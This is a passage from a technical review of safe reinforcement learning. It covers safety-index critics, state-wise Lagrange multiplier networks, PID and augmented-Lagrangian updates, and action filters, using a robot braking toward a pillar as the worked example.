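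*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) instead bounds the error in the predicted state and multiplies that bound by the greatest sensitivity of the safety function. The resulting margin can be larger than necessary. For the pillar index at distances up to 2 m, the greatest sensitivity is 4, so a state error of 0.01 would require a margin of 0.04. At 0.9 m, that error changes the index by at most about 0.018.

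The basic conformal guarantee assumes that future errors resemble past ones. A policy that is still learning undermines this assumption because it changes which states the robot visits and favours actions whose danger the critic underestimates. Zhou and colleagues therefore widen the margin after each miss and narrow it slowly otherwise. *Neural Barriers* (2026) calculates its interval from weighted entries in a running queue of data.

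These adjustments control the rate of misses over time but don't protect each individual step. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), which adapts the threshold for switching to a backup policy, guarantees only the average rate of actions that its learned safety function rates as unsafe. At a failure rate of 5%, an episode of 300 steps would have about 15 misses. Many would be harmless, but *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) shows that high confidence in the barrier condition doesn't guarantee that a whole run is safe, so it calibrates a second time on complete trajectories.

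## How the prediction enters the policy gradient

SSAC's index-change critic never chooses an action itself. It influences the robot through the actor's training, where Ma and colleagues add one term to the loss of soft actor-critic. The SSAC actor minimises the average of

α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + λ(s) · Q_c(s, a)

over states from the replay buffer and actions from the current policy. Here λ(s) is the Lagrange multiplier for state s, which comes from a separate network. For now, treat it as a fixed number of zero or more.

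### The gradient of the actor's loss

To improve the policy, training needs to know how the loss changes with the policy's weights θ, but the action is a random sample. Soft actor-critic handles this by reparameterisation. It writes the action as a = f(ε; s), where ε is random noise from a fixed distribution (not the critic's error bound of the previous section). Once ε has a value, the action depends smoothly on the weights, and the chain rule gives the gradient

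α ∇_θ log π(a|s) + [α ∇_a log π(a|s) − ∇_a Q(s, a) + λ(s) ∇_a Q_c(s, a)] · ∇_θ f(ε; s).

The bracket is how the loss changes with the action, and ∇_θ f is how the action changes with the weights. Training moves the weights against this gradient, so the Q term pushes the action towards higher long-term reward, and the Q_c term pushes it towards a lower index at the next step with a strength proportional to λ(s).

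The two α terms keep the policy random. Suppose the robot's braking level is a = μ + wε, where μ is the mean, w is the spread and ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Then log π(a|s) equals −ε²/2 − log w plus a constant. This expression does not contain μ, so the α terms push the policy toward a wider spread but not toward harder or softer braking.

The critics and the multiplier stay fixed during this update, and the policy gradient uses only the slope of Q_c. If the output of Q_c were 0.02 too high everywhere, the gradient would be the same. A constant error like this affects the policy only through λ(s), whose training uses the critic's value. An error in the slope, like the ripples described earlier, immediately misdirects the policy update.

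### Balancing reward against the index

For the robot 1 m from the pillar and approaching at 1 m/s, Q_c falls by about 0.109 for each extra m/s² of braking. Suppose Q falls by 0.05, because braking delays the robot's arrival at its goal. One more unit of braking then changes the loss by

0.05 − 0.109λ,

which is zero at λ ≈ 0.46. With a smaller λ the policy learns to brake less, even if it is breaking the safe action condition. With a larger λ it learns to brake more, even if it already meets the condition.

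If both slopes were constant, the policy would drift to one end of its braking range. More realistically, each extra unit of braking lowers Q by more than the last. If the slope of Q is proportional to the braking level and reaches −0.05 at 1.74 m/s², the least braking that meets the condition, the mean braking level settles at about 3.8λ. With λ = 0.3 the mean is 1.14 m/s², which breaks the condition by 0.066, while λ = 0.6 gives 2.28 m/s², which meets it with 0.058 to spare.

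Even at λ = 0.46, the policy is safe only on average. With a temperature α of 0.01, the spread w in this example settles at about 0.59 m/s², so half the sampled actions brake too gently. The other half brake harder and offset these in the loss, because the average of Q_c is zero. Running the policy at its mean action, as is common when testing soft actor-critic, removes this randomness but leaves the robot exactly at the limit.

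Ma and colleagues do not clip the safety term at zero, so any positive λ(s) continues to reward caution after the condition is met. For example, the robot can coast safely at 0.5 m/s, but the multiplier network may give that state a λ of 0.3 because nearby, faster states need a positive λ. If the penalty for braking is the same there, the policy learns to brake at about 1.14 m/s² for no benefit. Ideally, λ(s) would fall to zero in such states.

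An alternative is to penalise max{0, Q_c}², which has no gradient once an action meets the condition and prevents safe samples from offsetting unsafe ones. However, its gradient shrinks as an unsafe action approaches the limit, so with a fixed weight the policy stops slightly short of meeting the condition. Ignoring the policy's randomness, a weight of 10 gives 1.56 m/s² in the braking example and breaks the condition by 0.02. A weight of 100 reduces the violation to 0.002. The unclipped term can reach the limit exactly if λ(s) has the right value.

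### Searching for a nearby safe action

Another approach checks each proposed action and corrects it before the robot carries it out. The implicit safe set algorithm of Zhao and colleagues looks among the actions that satisfy the safe action condition for the one closest to the proposed action. It needs a black-box simulator that returns the next state for any state and action, but it doesn't need the simulator's equations.

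The algorithm starts at a rejected proposal and moves outward in several random directions, doubling its step each time. It drops any direction that leaves the range of possible actions. When a direction reaches a safe action, the algorithm repeatedly halves the interval between the last unsafe action and the first safe one. It then executes the safe action it has found that is closest to the proposal.

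Suppose the robot proposes braking at 0.5 m/s² and the first step is 0.25. In the simulator, 0.75 and 1.25 fail the safety check and 2.25 passes. Repeatedly halving the interval between 1.25 and 2.25 gives 1.75, just above the true limit of 1.74, after nine simulator calls, including the check of the original proposal. If every direction fails, the algorithm samples the whole action range on an increasingly fine grid, then searches along the line between the proposal and a safe sample.

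In Safety Gym, Zhao and colleagues combined the search with PPO. They report no violations during training and 95% ± 9% of the reward of leading safe learning methods. The search passes no gradient to the policy, which learns from the rewards that follow the corrected actions.

Simulation took 98% of the method's computing time. Increasing the number of directions from 3 to 10 raised the return by about a third but more than tripled the time. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Ma and colleagues could not run it in their driving experiment because the traffic simulator SUMO could not reset its vehicles.

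When Zhao and colleagues ran the search on their Gaussian process model instead of a simulator, the guarantee held at each step only with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, this allows an average of three failures in 300 steps.

### Charging the policy for corrected actions

A filter that prevents every violation also removes the experience from which the policy could learn to avoid them. S-3PO, the method that Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learn with Imagination*, introduced, keeps the implicit safe set search during training but charges the policy an imagined cost:

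Δφ = φ(next state under the proposed action) − φ(next state under the executed action).

If the search changes the robot's braking from 0.5 to 1.75 m/s², the next safety index is 0.129 instead of 0.266, and the imagined cost is about 0.136. An action that passes unchanged has an imagined cost of zero.

S-3PO limits the expected maximum of this cost over an episode to zero. To express the maximum as a sum, it tracks the highest cost so far and counts only increases above it. Imagined costs of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05 give increases of 0.02, 0.08 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 0.10. A second critic learns to predict these increases, and a TRPO-style policy update uses its estimates. No gradient passes through the search or the simulator, and the trained policy can run without either.

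Li and colleagues tested this with a simple simulated robot that has to reach a goal without entering hazards. With one hazard, the search corrected 2.9% of S-3PO's actions at the end of training. It corrected 27% for a TRPO policy trained with the same search but without the imagined cost, so the TRPO policy had come to rely on the search.

In tests with the search switched off, S-3PO had no cost with one or four hazards. With eight hazards, its average cost per episode was 0.17, compared with 0.52 for unconstrained TRPO and 0.07 for a constrained method that had never used a filter. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, so the comparison with the constrained method is weak evidence against S-3PO.

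Even with the search switched on, the TRPO policy still had a small cost in training, about 0.014 per episode with four hazards and 0.015 with eight. The safety proof assumes vanishingly short time steps and at most one critical obstacle at a time, and the second assumption may not hold in a crowded arena.

Li and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for the size of the correction. This worked less well than the imagined cost, which is plausible because a large change in the action can affect safety less than a small one.

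### A filter with a learned linear model

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) avoids the simulator search by learning a model simple enough for a fast solver. It adds 32 nonlinear features to the state and fits a linear model of how the state and features change with the action. The approach comes from Koopman operator theory, in which nonlinear motion can become linear when described by suitable functions of the state.

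If the barrier function is also linear in these numbers, the safety condition is a linear inequality in the action. Finding the nearest action that satisfies it is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. Kushwaha and Biron tighten the condition by the 95th percentile of the model's errors on held-out data. If no action can satisfy the condition, the solver relaxes it for that step, and the guarantee no longer holds.

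The reward critic learns from executed actions. If it learned from proposed actions instead, it would credit a proposal of 0.5 m/s² with the results of braking at 1.75 m/s². The actor's loss evaluates this critic at the proposed action and adds a clipped, squared penalty for breaking the safety condition. Gradients flow through the critic and the penalty but not through the solver. The penalty is important because the critic's estimates for unsafe actions are unreliable, since the filter keeps those actions out of its training data.

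The results varied widely between tasks. For a cart that must balance a pole while staying within 0.2 m of the centre, Kushwaha and Biron report no violations with the filter and a 23% violation rate for soft actor-critic alone, with almost the same return. But both methods had an average cost of 9.6 per episode. Also, the reported minimum barrier value is about 1.94, although the distance to either limit can't exceed 0.4 m while the cart is within bounds. The filter may therefore have used a looser limit than the task did.

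For a simulated drone following a path, the filter reduced violations from 12.5% to 0.4% and lowered the return from 196 to 171. To do this, the filter needed a barrier that combined altitude with vertical speed, for the same reason that the safety index includes closing speed. An ordinary reward penalty did nearly as well on safety, with 0.7% violations, and kept the return at 193.

The filter failed on a two-legged walker with a speed limit. Violations fell from 78% to 37%, but soft actor-critic with a single Lagrange multiplier reached 3.3%. A linear model can't capture the sudden changes when a foot hits the ground, and the error margin was 0.70, compared with 0.0009 for the cart.

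At the reported minimum barrier value of −7.8, the condition requires a predicted value of at least −0.08 at the next step. Probably no action can achieve that, so the solver has to relax the condition. Kushwaha and Biron argue instead that any action satisfies the condition once the walker is far above the speed limit.

They also tried a stricter condition that let the walker use up at most 70% of its safety margin in one step, instead of 90%. In the single run with this setting, the filter overrode 85% of the actions and the policy never learned to walk properly. Its average return was about 26, compared with 2,607 at the original setting. The violation rate was only 6.7%, mostly because the walker was hardly moving.

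### A correction that passes gradients

The filter that Ju and colleagues built for their four-legged robot replaces the solver with a formula. It approximates the safety critic by a straight line around the proposed action and moves the action just far enough along the critic's slope. Applied to SSAC's critic, the same idea would be

corrected action = a − max{Q_c(s, a), 0} · g / ‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient of Q_c with respect to the action. For a proposed 0.5 m/s², Q_c is 0.1355 and g is −0.109, so the correction adds 1.24 and gives 1.74 m/s² without a search. This works because Q_c is almost a straight line here. If the critic wrongly predicted a slope of −0.01, the formula would add 13.6 m/s². Ju and colleagues put an extra term in the denominator that shrinks the correction when the critics in their ensemble disagree.

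The correction formula is differentiable, so the policy can be trained through it. Training adds a small loss equal to the squared distance between the policy's mean action and the corrected action, and the gradient of this loss flows through the correction into the policy. Because the filter uses a state-action critic, it needs no dynamics model when the robot runs.

When Ju and colleagues added action noise or pushed the robot in simulation, this method kept it upright more often than PPO alone or PPO with a one-step neural barrier. Critics that predicted 25 steps (half a second) ahead gave the best compromise. With 50 steps, the filter became too conservative and returns fell. The state-action critic had an advantage under changed conditions, except under frequent action noise, where the version that used a simulator did better.

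### Trained policies and filters compared

After training, SSAC chooses actions using only its policy network. It doesn't query a simulator or solve an optimisation problem, but nothing checks the chosen action either. Training reduces a loss averaged over many states, and a weight change that improves braking in one state can worsen it in another. The policy will also make mistakes early in training, before the critic and multiplier have learned anything useful. A filter with an accurate model can prevent those mistakes from the first step.

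Filters also pick the safe action nearest to the proposed one, which may not be the best safe action. If a robot is heading for a pillar, the nearest safe action may be to brake, although steering around the pillar a second earlier would have taken less time. Ma and colleagues give this as a reason to optimise the whole policy. But a policy that trains with a filter can also learn to steer earlier, and in their Safety Gym tests the implicit safe set method earned rewards similar to SSAC's.

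Some filters need no dynamics model. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) train a separate safety Q-function and replace any action whose value falls below a threshold with the highest-valued action. The task policy receives no gradient from the filter, so a designer can swap in another policy without retraining the filter.

Sue and colleagues' proof covers only the optimal Q-function, for which the correct threshold is zero. To allow for learning errors, they raised the threshold to about 67 in a simulated driving task. All their test episodes were then safe, and the average return was the highest among the methods with only safe test episodes. They also used the filter to keep a real soft robotic limb within a set region.

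SSAC's critic could serve as a similar filter by rejecting any action with a positive Q_c. This would catch unsafe samples from a policy that is safe only on average, but it would miss the critic's own mistakes because the policy has trained on the same predictions. A separate model or simulator is more likely to detect those errors.

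## One Lagrange multiplier for every state

The right value of λ(s) depends on the state. When the robot is 1 m from the pillar, λ(s) is about 0.46 at 1 m/s but 0 at 0.5 m/s, where coasting is safe. Position and speed vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states, each with its own constraint and multiplier. FAC and SSAC represent these multipliers with a multiplier network.

### Replacing a sum with samples

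Let F(s) be the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit in state s, so the constraint is F(s) ≤ 0. In FAC, F(s) is the cost critic's prediction minus the limit d. In SSAC, it is the output of the index-change critic Q_c, averaged over the policy's actions.

With one constraint per state, the quantity to minimise is

−J(π) + Σ λ(s) · F(s),

where the sum covers every start state from which some policy can stay within the limit. A program can't compute this sum. It has infinitely many terms, and the learner doesn't know in advance which states belong in it. Ma and colleagues therefore minimise an expectation over start states instead:

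E[−V(s) + λ(s) · F(s)].

They prove that this gives the same optimal policy. The proof uses p(s), the probability of starting in s. Wherever p(s) is positive, p(s)·F(s) ≤ 0 holds exactly when F(s) ≤ 0, so multiplying each constraint by p(s) doesn't change which policies satisfy it. The multiplication also turns the sum into an average, which they can estimate from a batch of sampled states.

The change also makes the multipliers easier to interpret. Suppose two start states have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and both have a multiplier of 5 in the expectation. In the original sum, their multipliers would be 4.5 and 0.5. The expectation multiplies a state's reward and penalty by the same probability, so λ(s) is the weight of safety relative to reward in that state, however rare the state is.

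In practice, FAC samples states from the replay buffer rather than only from the start states. For a state unlike any in the buffer, λ(s) is just the network's extrapolation.

### What the multiplier's value means

The multiplier network trains by dual ascent, the same rule that raised and lowered the single multiplier λ earlier. Its weights ξ change by

ξ ← ξ + (step size) × F(s) · ∇_ξ λ(s),

averaged over a batch. The multiplier for a state can settle in only two ways. Either F(s) is zero, or F(s) is negative and λ(s) has already dropped to zero. In both cases

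λ(s) · F(s) = 0,

a condition called complementary slackness. At 0.5 m/s the robot is in the second case, with λ = 0. At 1 m/s it is in the first, because the penalty holds braking exactly at the limit of 1.74 m/s².

λ may also never settle, because no available action satisfies the constraint. Suppose the robot can brake at no more than 2 m/s² and approaches at 2 m/s from the same distance. It would need to brake at about 3.33 m/s² to stop the index from rising. Even at full braking, F is 0.14, so every update raises λ again. As λ grows, the reward stops mattering in that state and the policy learns to brake as hard as it can.

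Ma and colleagues interpret a trained multiplier as a safety indicator. Zero means the state is safely inside the limit, a finite positive value means the policy is at the limit, and unbounded growth means no policy can meet the limit. In SSAC, unbounded growth indicates that the set of safe actions is empty. This can happen because no policy can keep the system safe from that state or because the safety index is badly chosen.

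A network's output is always finite, so this reading needs a threshold. Ma and colleagues used 2, based on the ratio between the average gradients of the reward and cost values, which estimates a typical finite multiplier, like the 0.46 in the braking example. A state where safety requires giving up an unusually large amount of reward could exceed 2 and still have a safe action. But the state at 2 m/s would stay below 2 for its first 13 updates if λ started at 0 and rose by 0.14 each time.

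Their evidence for the indicator is two episodes. In one, the multiplier rose far above 2 near a moving block, the robot turned and waited, and the multiplier fell once the block had moved away. That looks sensible, but they had no independent record of which states were inevitably unsafe. Such states also disrupt training, because their penalties keep growing and change weights that the policy uses in all other states. Ma and colleagues warn that continuing to optimise the policy on them harms performance.

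### How well FAC worked

Ma and colleagues also tested FAC on Point-Button, a Safety Gym task in which some obstacles move. They again used a cost critic and a 10% limit on unsafe steps. The other methods limit the average cost. CPO tries to keep each policy update within that limit, and the two Lagrangian methods each use one scalar multiplier.

| Method | Return | Unsafe steps | Test episodes over the limit (of 100) |
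|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |

The difference in unsafe episodes is large, but the multiplier network may not explain all of it. FAC's average rate was well below 10%, so most of its episodes would have met the limit even if they varied as much as those of the other methods. A scalar method might have had fewer unsafe episodes with a tighter limit. FAC also builds on soft actor-critic, while the other methods use different learning algorithms.

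Limits on each state don't always reduce the return. On three walking robots with a speed limit of 1.5, FAC had the highest return of the four methods and stayed within the limit on average. For the four-legged Ant, its return was 2,121, compared with 2,017 for TRPO-Lagrangian, which went slightly over the limit.

*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) made a fairer comparison by building FAC and a scalar Lagrangian method on the same learner. In a driving simulator with heavy traffic, FAC's cost per episode was 3.3 and the scalar method's was 9.2, though FAC reached its destination in 68% of episodes and the scalar method in 74%. In a simpler task that only required the car to keep to a speed limit, the two had almost the same cost (7.8 and 7.3). This fits the argument for state-wise multipliers, since danger depends much more on the situation in heavy traffic than in the speed-limit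 task.

FAC's results in the simulator were especially sensitive to the learning rate of the multiplier network. *SafeRL-Kit* therefore offers a fixed penalty, κ · max{0, F(s)}, as an alternative to training a multiplier. The penalized problem has the same solution as the constrained problem if κ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. In the braking example, any κ above 0.46 is large enough. With κ = 5, the driving cost was 4.3 and the success rate was 73%, so most of the safety gain remained.

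*EigenSafe* (2025) states that the multiplier should in theory depend on the state and action, but in its experiments a single trained scalar grew large enough to enforce the constraint.

### Why training oscillates

The robot in the earlier example chooses a speed x, earns 8x − x² and must keep x at or below 2. It jumped straight to its best speed for each λ, but a neural policy moves there gradually. Suppose its speed changes at a rate of 8 − 2x − λ, the slope of its penalised reward, while λ changes at a rate of 4(x − 2).

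When x = 4 and λ = 0 at the start, the speed x falls past the limit of 2 to about 1.67, rises to 2.05, and keeps oscillating by smaller amounts. λ rises as long as x is above 2, so it peaks just when the speed reaches the limit, and this high λ pushes the speed below it.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The usual update makes λ proportional to the accumulated excess, which engineers call integral control, and its response lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Their remedy, a PID multiplier, adds two faster terms:

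λ = max{0, K_P · (current excess) + K_I · (accumulated excess) + K_D · (latest rise in cost)}.

The K_P term reacts immediately to a violation, and the K_D term reacts while the cost is still rising towards the limit. In the speed example, adding a proportional term with K_P = 2 makes x approach 2 without crossing it.

In four Safety Gym tasks, the proportional term reduced the total violation during training over a wide range of K_I. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and returns fell. Stooke and colleagues found that the derivative term could keep the cost from overshooting even when its estimates were noisy.

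Later tests were less favourable. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and PID updates of a scalar multiplier on four navigation tasks, measuring how often the cost exceeded the limit after first reaching it. PID cut this share from 45% to 17% on the Circle task and from 21% to 2% on Push. It did slightly worse than ordinary updates on Button (27% against 24%), and on Goal the cost under PID never reached the limit.

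Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, with no derivative term. Its integral coefficient was 0.0001, while the step size of the ordinary update was 0.035, so the PID multiplier may have risen too slowly on Goal. But needing the right coefficients is itself a drawback. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that lowering the derivative coefficient K_D from 1 to 0.001 raised the violation rate from 51% to 99.8% in a car-pushing task. *LOCU* (2026) reports that PID with several constraints was fairly stable only in a narrow range of settings.

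A constant multiplier isn't clearly better than an adaptive one. Spoor and colleagues trained agents with many fixed values of λ and found that the best value differed between tasks. Ordinary updates to λ matched the best fixed value on Circle and Goal and earned a higher return on Button and Push. The researchers think this is because an adaptive multiplier lets the agent pursue reward first and corrects it afterwards.

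### How a network makes the oscillation worse

A scalar multiplier can only be too high or too low, but a multiplier network can also change λ in the wrong states because all states share its weights. Suppose λ = b + m·v, where v is the robot's closing speed, and the policy exceeds the limit by 0.1 at 1 m/s. With a step size of 1, dual ascent adds 0.1 to both b and m. This raises λ by 0.2 at 1 m/s, twice the intended step, and by 0.15 at 0.5 m/s, where the robot can coast safely.

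Zhang and colleagues, who proposed a remedy for this problem in May 2026, also describe the opposite error. Multipliers are prone to the same cycle of forgetting as cost critics. Once the policy avoids a hazard, training on other states can lower the multipliers near it, and the policy returns to the hazard.

Ma and colleagues tried to slow the multiplier down. In Safety Gym, they updated the policy on every 4th gradient step and the multiplier network on every 12th, and they didn't start training the multiplier network until the predicted cost came close to the limit. But their learning rates partly cancel the delay. Per gradient step, the multiplier's rate starts at a little over half the policy's and ends at about 1.7 times the policy's. They report that these tricks helped a lot but still list oscillation among FAC's unsolved problems.

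PID control is hard to transfer to a network because it needs the accumulated excess for each multiplier, and a robot with continuous states almost never returns to the same state.

### ALaM: a quadratic penalty and a regression target

Zhang and colleagues address this problem with the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM), which changes both the policy's loss and how the multiplier network learns.

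In the policy's loss, a quadratic penalty joins the usual term λ(s)·F(s). The safety part becomes

λ(s) · m + (ρ/2) · m², where m = max{F(s), −λ(s)/ρ}

and ρ is the penalty factor. The slope of this expression with respect to F(s) is max{λ(s) + ρF(s), 0}, which acts as the effective multiplier. It responds to a violation immediately, before the network has learned anything. In the speed example, a penalty with ρ = 2 damps the swings exactly as the proportional term with K_P = 2 does, a similarity that Stooke and colleagues had pointed out for penalty methods in general.

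The maximum in m removes needless caution. In the previous section, a multiplier of 0.3 caused the robot to learn to brake at 0.5 m/s for no benefit. When the robot coasts at that speed, F is −0.273. With ρ = 5, the effective multiplier is max{0.3 − 1.365, 0} = 0, so the robot has no incentive to brake.

After the policy update, ALaM sets a target for the multiplier in each sampled state, equal to the effective multiplier:

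target = max{λ(s) + ρF(s), 0}.

Suppose the speed example is a single state, with λ = 0 and ρ = 4. The policy now maximises 8x − x² − 2(x − 2)², and its best speed is 2.67, so F is 0.67 and the target for λ is 0 + 4 × 0.67 = 2.67. If λ moves all the way to the target, the next speed is 2.22 and the next target is 3.56. The update after that gives 2.07 and 3.85. The values steadily approach x = 2 and λ = 4, whereas an ordinary update with a step size of 4 made λ alternate between 0 and 8 forever.

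Once every 200 policy steps, ALaM takes five small gradient steps to move the network's output λ(s) toward its target. These steps reduce the average squared difference between the two, treating the target as a constant. To estimate F(s), ALaM samples five actions from the policy and takes the larger of two cost critics' predictions for each.

Zhang and colleagues argue that regression follows the intended multipliers more closely than gradient ascent on the weights does. But where the target is positive, the first regression step has the gradient −2ρF(s) · ∇λ(s), so it moves the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, and the two methods differ more in safe states.

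Suppose the coasting robot, with F = −0.273, has a multiplier λ of only 0.02. Gradient ascent still adjusts the weights to lower λ, in proportion to 0.273, which can also lower λ in nearby dangerous states. With regression, the target is 0, so the adjustment is proportional to 0.02 and stops once λ reaches zero.

The penalty factor ρ grows during training. After each multiplier update, ALaM computes the root mean square of m over the batch. If this exceeds 1/ρ, ALaM multiplies ρ by 1.01, up to a cap of 5. If ρ started at 1, it would need 162 increases to reach the cap, which would take at least 32,400 policy steps. The cap prevents exploding gradients, and in classical theory a large enough finite ρ recovers the constrained solution.

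### Tests of ALaM

Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five random seeds each. The tasks range from steering a point robot around obstacles to making a simulated Ant run within a speed limit. All the Lagrangian methods in the comparison used soft actor-critic, which removes one of the doubts about FAC's original tests.

Both the scalar multiplier and FAC's network oscillated strongly. On the harder Button tasks, the scalar method exceeded the limits by a wide margin, while FAC became too conservative and lost return. PID control was steadier but often had lower return. ALaM had the best combination of return and cost averaged over the eight tasks.

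An ablation kept the rest of ALaM but trained the multiplier network by gradient ascent. This version oscillated more and did worse on both return and safety, so the quadratic penalty alone doesn't account for the improvement. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of regression from the effect of cutting off its targets at zero.

ALaM's maps of the learned multipliers also looked more plausible than FAC's. As the robot's speed increased, the region of high multipliers in ALaM's maps spread outwards from the obstacles, which fits the longer braking distance. FAC's network gave almost every position a high multiplier at high speed.

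These tests used a cost critic with a tolerance of 0.1 on the discounted cost. This tolerance corresponds to about one unsafe step in 1,000 under the conversion that Ma and colleagues use, compared with one in ten in FAC's Safety Gym tests. Zhang and colleagues did not try ALaM with an index-change critic.

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, by Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025), pairs a multiplier network with the safety index in highway driving. Its cost is the change in the index that SSAC's critic predicts, cut off at −0.1 so that the policy gains little from extra caution. Its critic adds up these costs over many steps, unlike SSAC's one-step critic.

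ALaM's cut-off at zero might help SSAC more than it helps a method with a cost critic. With a tolerance of 0.1, the true F of a cost critic never falls below −0.1, whereas the index-change critic's output can be far lower in safe states. But the cap on ρ would probably need retuning. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the best λ by 10. Changing the index's units would also rescale the best λ.

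## When a safe action exists

Every method so far, whether it trains a policy or corrects its actions, needs an action that meets the safe action condition. If one always exists and the policy always chooses it, a system that starts with φ ≤ 0 and φ0 ≤ 0 stays safe forever. But a robot can only brake so hard, and a badly chosen index can leave it with no action that meets the condition, even in states where it could easily stop.

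### Why the system stays safe

Suppose φ(s) ≤ 0 and the robot takes an action from the safe action set. Because η is never negative, max{φ(s) − η, 0} equals 0, so φ(s') ≤ 0. The same argument applies to every later step, so φ never becomes positive as long as the robot keeps taking safe actions.

This doesn't yet settle the distance rule, since φ can be negative inside the forbidden zone if the robot is retreating. To enter the zone, the robot would have to pass through d = d_min while the distance was shrinking. At d = d_min the two distance terms in the index cancel, and φ ≤ 0 becomes

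σ − k·ḋ ≤ 0, or ḋ ≥ σ/k.

With σ = 0.04 and k = 1, the distance is growing by at least 0.04 m/s at that point, so the robot can't be entering the unsafe region. The set of states where φ and φ0 are both at or below zero is therefore forward invariant.

The second half of the proof treats time as continuous. With discrete time steps, a robot could cross the boundary before the next measurement. For an index with n = 1, Zhao and colleagues (2024) rule this out by requiring the margin σ to exceed the largest distance the robot can close in one step. At 1 m/s and ten steps per second, σ must be more than 0.1 m. This requirement is sufficient but often stricter than necessary.

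The proof also needs deterministic dynamics, because if a wheel sometimes slips, an action that usually lowers φ can raise it. The policy has to meet the condition exactly in every state it visits, and the convergence proofs address whether training produces such a policy. The index also has to be valid, or there may be no safe action to choose.

SSAC assumes a valid safety index rather than learning one. Ma and colleagues assume that the safe action set is nonempty in every possible start state, and they impose their constraint on the same states. The proof also requires a safe action in every state the robot reaches later. This is equivalent to their assumption only if the possible start states include all of those later states. In practice, Ma and colleagues choose the index parameters with a design rule meant to cover the whole state space.

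### A rule for braking

For the robot heading straight at the pillar, such a rule follows from the index's rate of change given earlier. With n = 2, closing speed v and braking a, it is

φ̇ = 2·d·v − k·a.

When φ = 0, the robot must be able to stop it from rising, so its strongest braking a_max has to satisfy

k·a_max ≥ 2·d·v.

The original safe set algorithm assumed unlimited control, so any positive k worked. With limited brakes, whether a safe action exists depends on k. At φ = 0 the distance is d = √(0.13 + k·v), so the right-hand side of the inequality grows with speed, and above some speed the inequality fails.

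Suppose a_max is 1.5 m/s². With k = 1, the inequality fails above about 0.78 m/s. Raising k to 2 increases this limit to about 1.02 m/s, but φ then reaches zero farther from the pillar. At 1 m/s, that distance is 1.06 m with k = 1 and 1.46 m with k = 2. Stopping from 1 m/s takes only about 0.33 m, so about 0.63 m is enough to keep the minimum distance of 0.3 m.

### A faulty index or a doomed state

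At 1 m from the pillar and 1 m/s, the index with k = 1 is 0.13. Full braking at 1.5 m/s² for one step raises it to about 0.156, so with η = 0 no action meets the condition. Yet the robot can stop in 0.33 m, 0.67 m from the pillar, and constant braking at 0.71 m/s² would be enough to keep the minimum distance. The index causes the problem, and changing k to 2 fixes it because any braking above about 0.91 m/s² then lowers φ.

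Conversely, a state can be inevitably unsafe even though its safe action set is nonempty. If the robot is 0.35 m from the pillar, still moving at 1 m/s and with k still 1, full braking lowers the index from 1.01 to 0.91, so a safe action exists. But after that step the robot is 0.26 m from the pillar and has already broken the distance rule.

An empty safe action set is therefore not a reliable sign that a state is inevitably unsafe. Neither is a growing multiplier in SSAC, because the multipliers grow without bound wherever no action meets the condition. In the first state, the multiplier would grow and push the robot to brake as hard as it can, although less than half that braking would be enough. In the second, it could stay finite even though the robot is about to break the rule.

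When the index is faulty, breaking the condition can be harmless. If the robot reaches φ = 0 at 1 m/s with k = 1 and brakes fully, φ rises to about 0.04, returns to zero in less than 0.3 seconds, and the robot stops 0.73 m from the pillar. But the proof does not cover this case, so the designer loses the guarantee even when the robot is in no danger.

### The implicit safe set rule

The rule that SSAC uses comes from the 2021 paper in which Zhao and colleagues introduced the implicit safe set algorithm. For η = 0 and a top closing speed of v_max, it requires

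n · (σ + d_min^n + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ a_max / v_max.

With n = 2, this is the braking inequality above, evaluated at top speed. Zhao and colleagues show that this single check covers every position, speed and heading of a robot on a plane. For n ≥ 1, the braking required is greatest at the highest speed and at the greatest distance where φ can be zero or positive. The worst heading is straight at the obstacle, because turning then does nothing at first to slow the approach.

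The proof assumes short time steps, a single critical obstacle, and a robot that can combine any acceleration and turning rate within its limits. It allows only one critical obstacle because an action that lowers the index for one pillar may raise it for another. For example, a robot backing away from one pillar towards a second may have no action that satisfies the safety condition for both.

In Safety Gym, Zhao and colleagues tested the available actions in a random state with a positive index. With an index based on distance alone, every action raised the index. Adding the speed term made some actions safe, and their number grew with k. But the robot also became more cautious as k grew, so its return fell. They conclude that the best k is the smallest one that gives every state a safe action.

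How much caution this requires depends heavily on n. For the robot with a_max = 1.5 m/s² and σ = 0.04, the table gives the smallest k that satisfies the inequality at φ = 0 for all speeds up to each top speed.

| Index | Smallest k up to 1 m/s | Distance demanded at 1 m/s | Smallest k up to 2 m/s | Distance demanded at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 1.90 | 1.42 m | 14.3 | 5.36 m |
| n = 1 | 0.67 | 1.01 m | 1.33 | 3.01 m |
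| n = ½ | 0.35 | 0.89 m | 0.45 | 2.21 m |
| Physical minimum | – | 0.63 m | – | 1.63 m |

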